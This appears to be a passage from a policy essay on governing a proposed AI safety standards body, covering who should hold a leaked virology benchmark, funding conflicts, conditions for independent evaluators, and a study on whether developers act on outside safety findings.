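MLCommons already holds AILuminate's hidden prompts, and a similar foundation could hold the virology questions. Its staff would have every answer and could split the score themselves. They could also search the web for leaked questions, but would need the founder's help to find out what the model had trained on.

A foundation has no product launch to protect, but it would depend on its founders for money. If it spent $30 million a year and each of its three founders contributed $8 million, losing one founder would cost it more than a quarter of its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them.

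Three writers, two of them former senior AI officials in the US government, suggest dividing the funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Retiring the virology test would change what a model has to pass, so that decision should belong to the part of the work that companies do not fund. This division is sensible if governments or philanthropists will pay year after year.

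#### Independent evaluators

If SecureBio or another evaluator held the test, no founder could retire it. SecureBio's virologists could also judge better than most engineers whether a question was out of date. They might be slow to give up a test they had built themselves, but other evaluators could point that out.

Although the evaluator's independence would protect the test, the founder could still stop using that evaluator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A founder could therefore choose a friendlier evaluator for the next model, and the public might never learn why.

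#### A government institute

Government officials have no products to sell, and they may know from classified sources whether terrorists are trying to use a technique a test covers. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can attract people who build good tests. Frazier argues that existing US government systems are not suited to detecting these risks or judging whether companies have dealt with them.

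Politics can replace commercial interest as a source of bias. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because that person had worked for Anthropic. A government anxious to stay ahead of China might want to drop a test that delays an American model, while a government in a dispute with the developer might want to keep a bad test. If the test were classified, outsiders could not check either decision.

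#### A rule for any holder

*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that safety standards should never fall below a level already set, a rule that would help here. Under this rule, a failed result on the virology test would stand until a replacement test was ready and the model had taken it.

The replacement would have to be at least as strict. The holder could check this by running some older models on both sets of questions. If they scored lower on the new set, a threshold of 40 would let more dangerous models through, and the holder would have to lower it. Virologists could also take the new test to provide a new human score. This would take time and money, but a founder that was right about the leak would still get its release somewhat later.

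### The founders' influence

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him arguing that everyone accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere has an interest in the dispute because it competes with the companies founding the body, but their rules would also affect its business.

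The independent board majority that Hassabis proposes would help with open conflicts, such as a vote on the virology test. It would help less with the many small decisions that reach the board only as staff recommendations, because SAFA would probably have to borrow or hire many of its staff from the developers. The board could limit the developers' influence by requiring waiting periods and publishing who worked on each test.

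The founders would also influence who counts as a frontier developer. If the label carries prestige, as Hassabis thinks it would, the founders have a reason to set a high threshold and keep the group small. They could also set it low enough to subject smaller rivals to the same checks. Independent experts should therefore choose the benchmarks and publish the reasons for any change before they know which companies it will affect.

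### Small and open-weight developers

A test suite costs about the same to run whether the developer is large or small. At a hypothetical $2 million per model, it would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 4% from one with sales of $50 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. But a small company can reach the frontier, as the Chinese start-up Moonshot did in July with Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

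Fees that rise with revenue, like W3C's, would spare small developers much of the cost. SAFA could also run the tests for them and charge the founders.

Open-weight developers would face a problem that money would not solve. Hassabis expects companies to work with the standards body on serious flaws found after release. Google can fix a model that runs on its own computers, but an open-weight developer cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly before release, including by trying to remove their safeguards, and more of these models may fail.

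The risk may justify that burden, but open-weight developers will be hard to persuade if companies that sell only closed models wrote the test. Hassabis proposed giving open-source developers seats on the board. Under SAFA's reported plans, most of them would not be included in the first round, so the founders could settle the rules before the developers most affected by them had any say.

### The evaluators' conditions

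In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside developers. More than 100 researchers and practitioners replied on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They set five conditions:

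1. Independence. AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator has full control over what it writes.
2. Several viewpoints. A company brings in more than one evaluator and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove only certain sensitive material, within a time limit.
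4. Protection from retaliation. An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion does not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
5. Access. Evaluators see what senior employees doing the same kind of work can see, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The fifth condition would let an evaluator search the training data for the leaked virology questions. The fourth would protect the evaluator if it found no leaked questions and the founder's launch had to be delayed.

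Many signatories work for evaluators, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter. Their case for more access therefore deserves close scrutiny, but most of the conditions would also restrict the evaluators. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun using a related set of terms called AEF-1.

SAFA would fail the first condition if its founders governed it and it also tested their models. It could more easily meet the conditions by leaving the tests to others and qualifying only auditors that also met them. Christiano clearly has the expertise, but a scientific adviser who also sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would have a clear conflict of interest when an OpenAI model failed a test.

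Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised another objection to Hassabis's original plan. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. SAFA's plan has no such timetable, and without government backing its founders could not make the tests compulsory for anyone else.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

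An evaluator can be independent and still have little effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of whether such evaluations have an effect. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

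The researchers then classed 211 of these as bad results for an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access.

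The researchers found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments did not make up for this, since the researchers could trace some effect on policy for just 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings behind the 86% figure. A developer may fix a flaw without saying so, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who showed that it needed one. It may also have good security reasons to keep quiet about a jailbreak. Casper signed the evaluators' letter and supports stronger outside testing. But even if companies had dealt with half of the 154, outsiders would struggle to tell which half unless the companies had publicly linked specific responses to the findings.

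The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs, like those in food, drug and transport regulation. SAFA could adopt a simple version from W3C, whose working groups must give reasons when they respond to outside comments. For example, it could give a member 60 days to state publicly, without dangerous details, whether it accepts a serious finding and what it has changed. A member could still refuse to change anything, but its customers and regulators would know it had refused.
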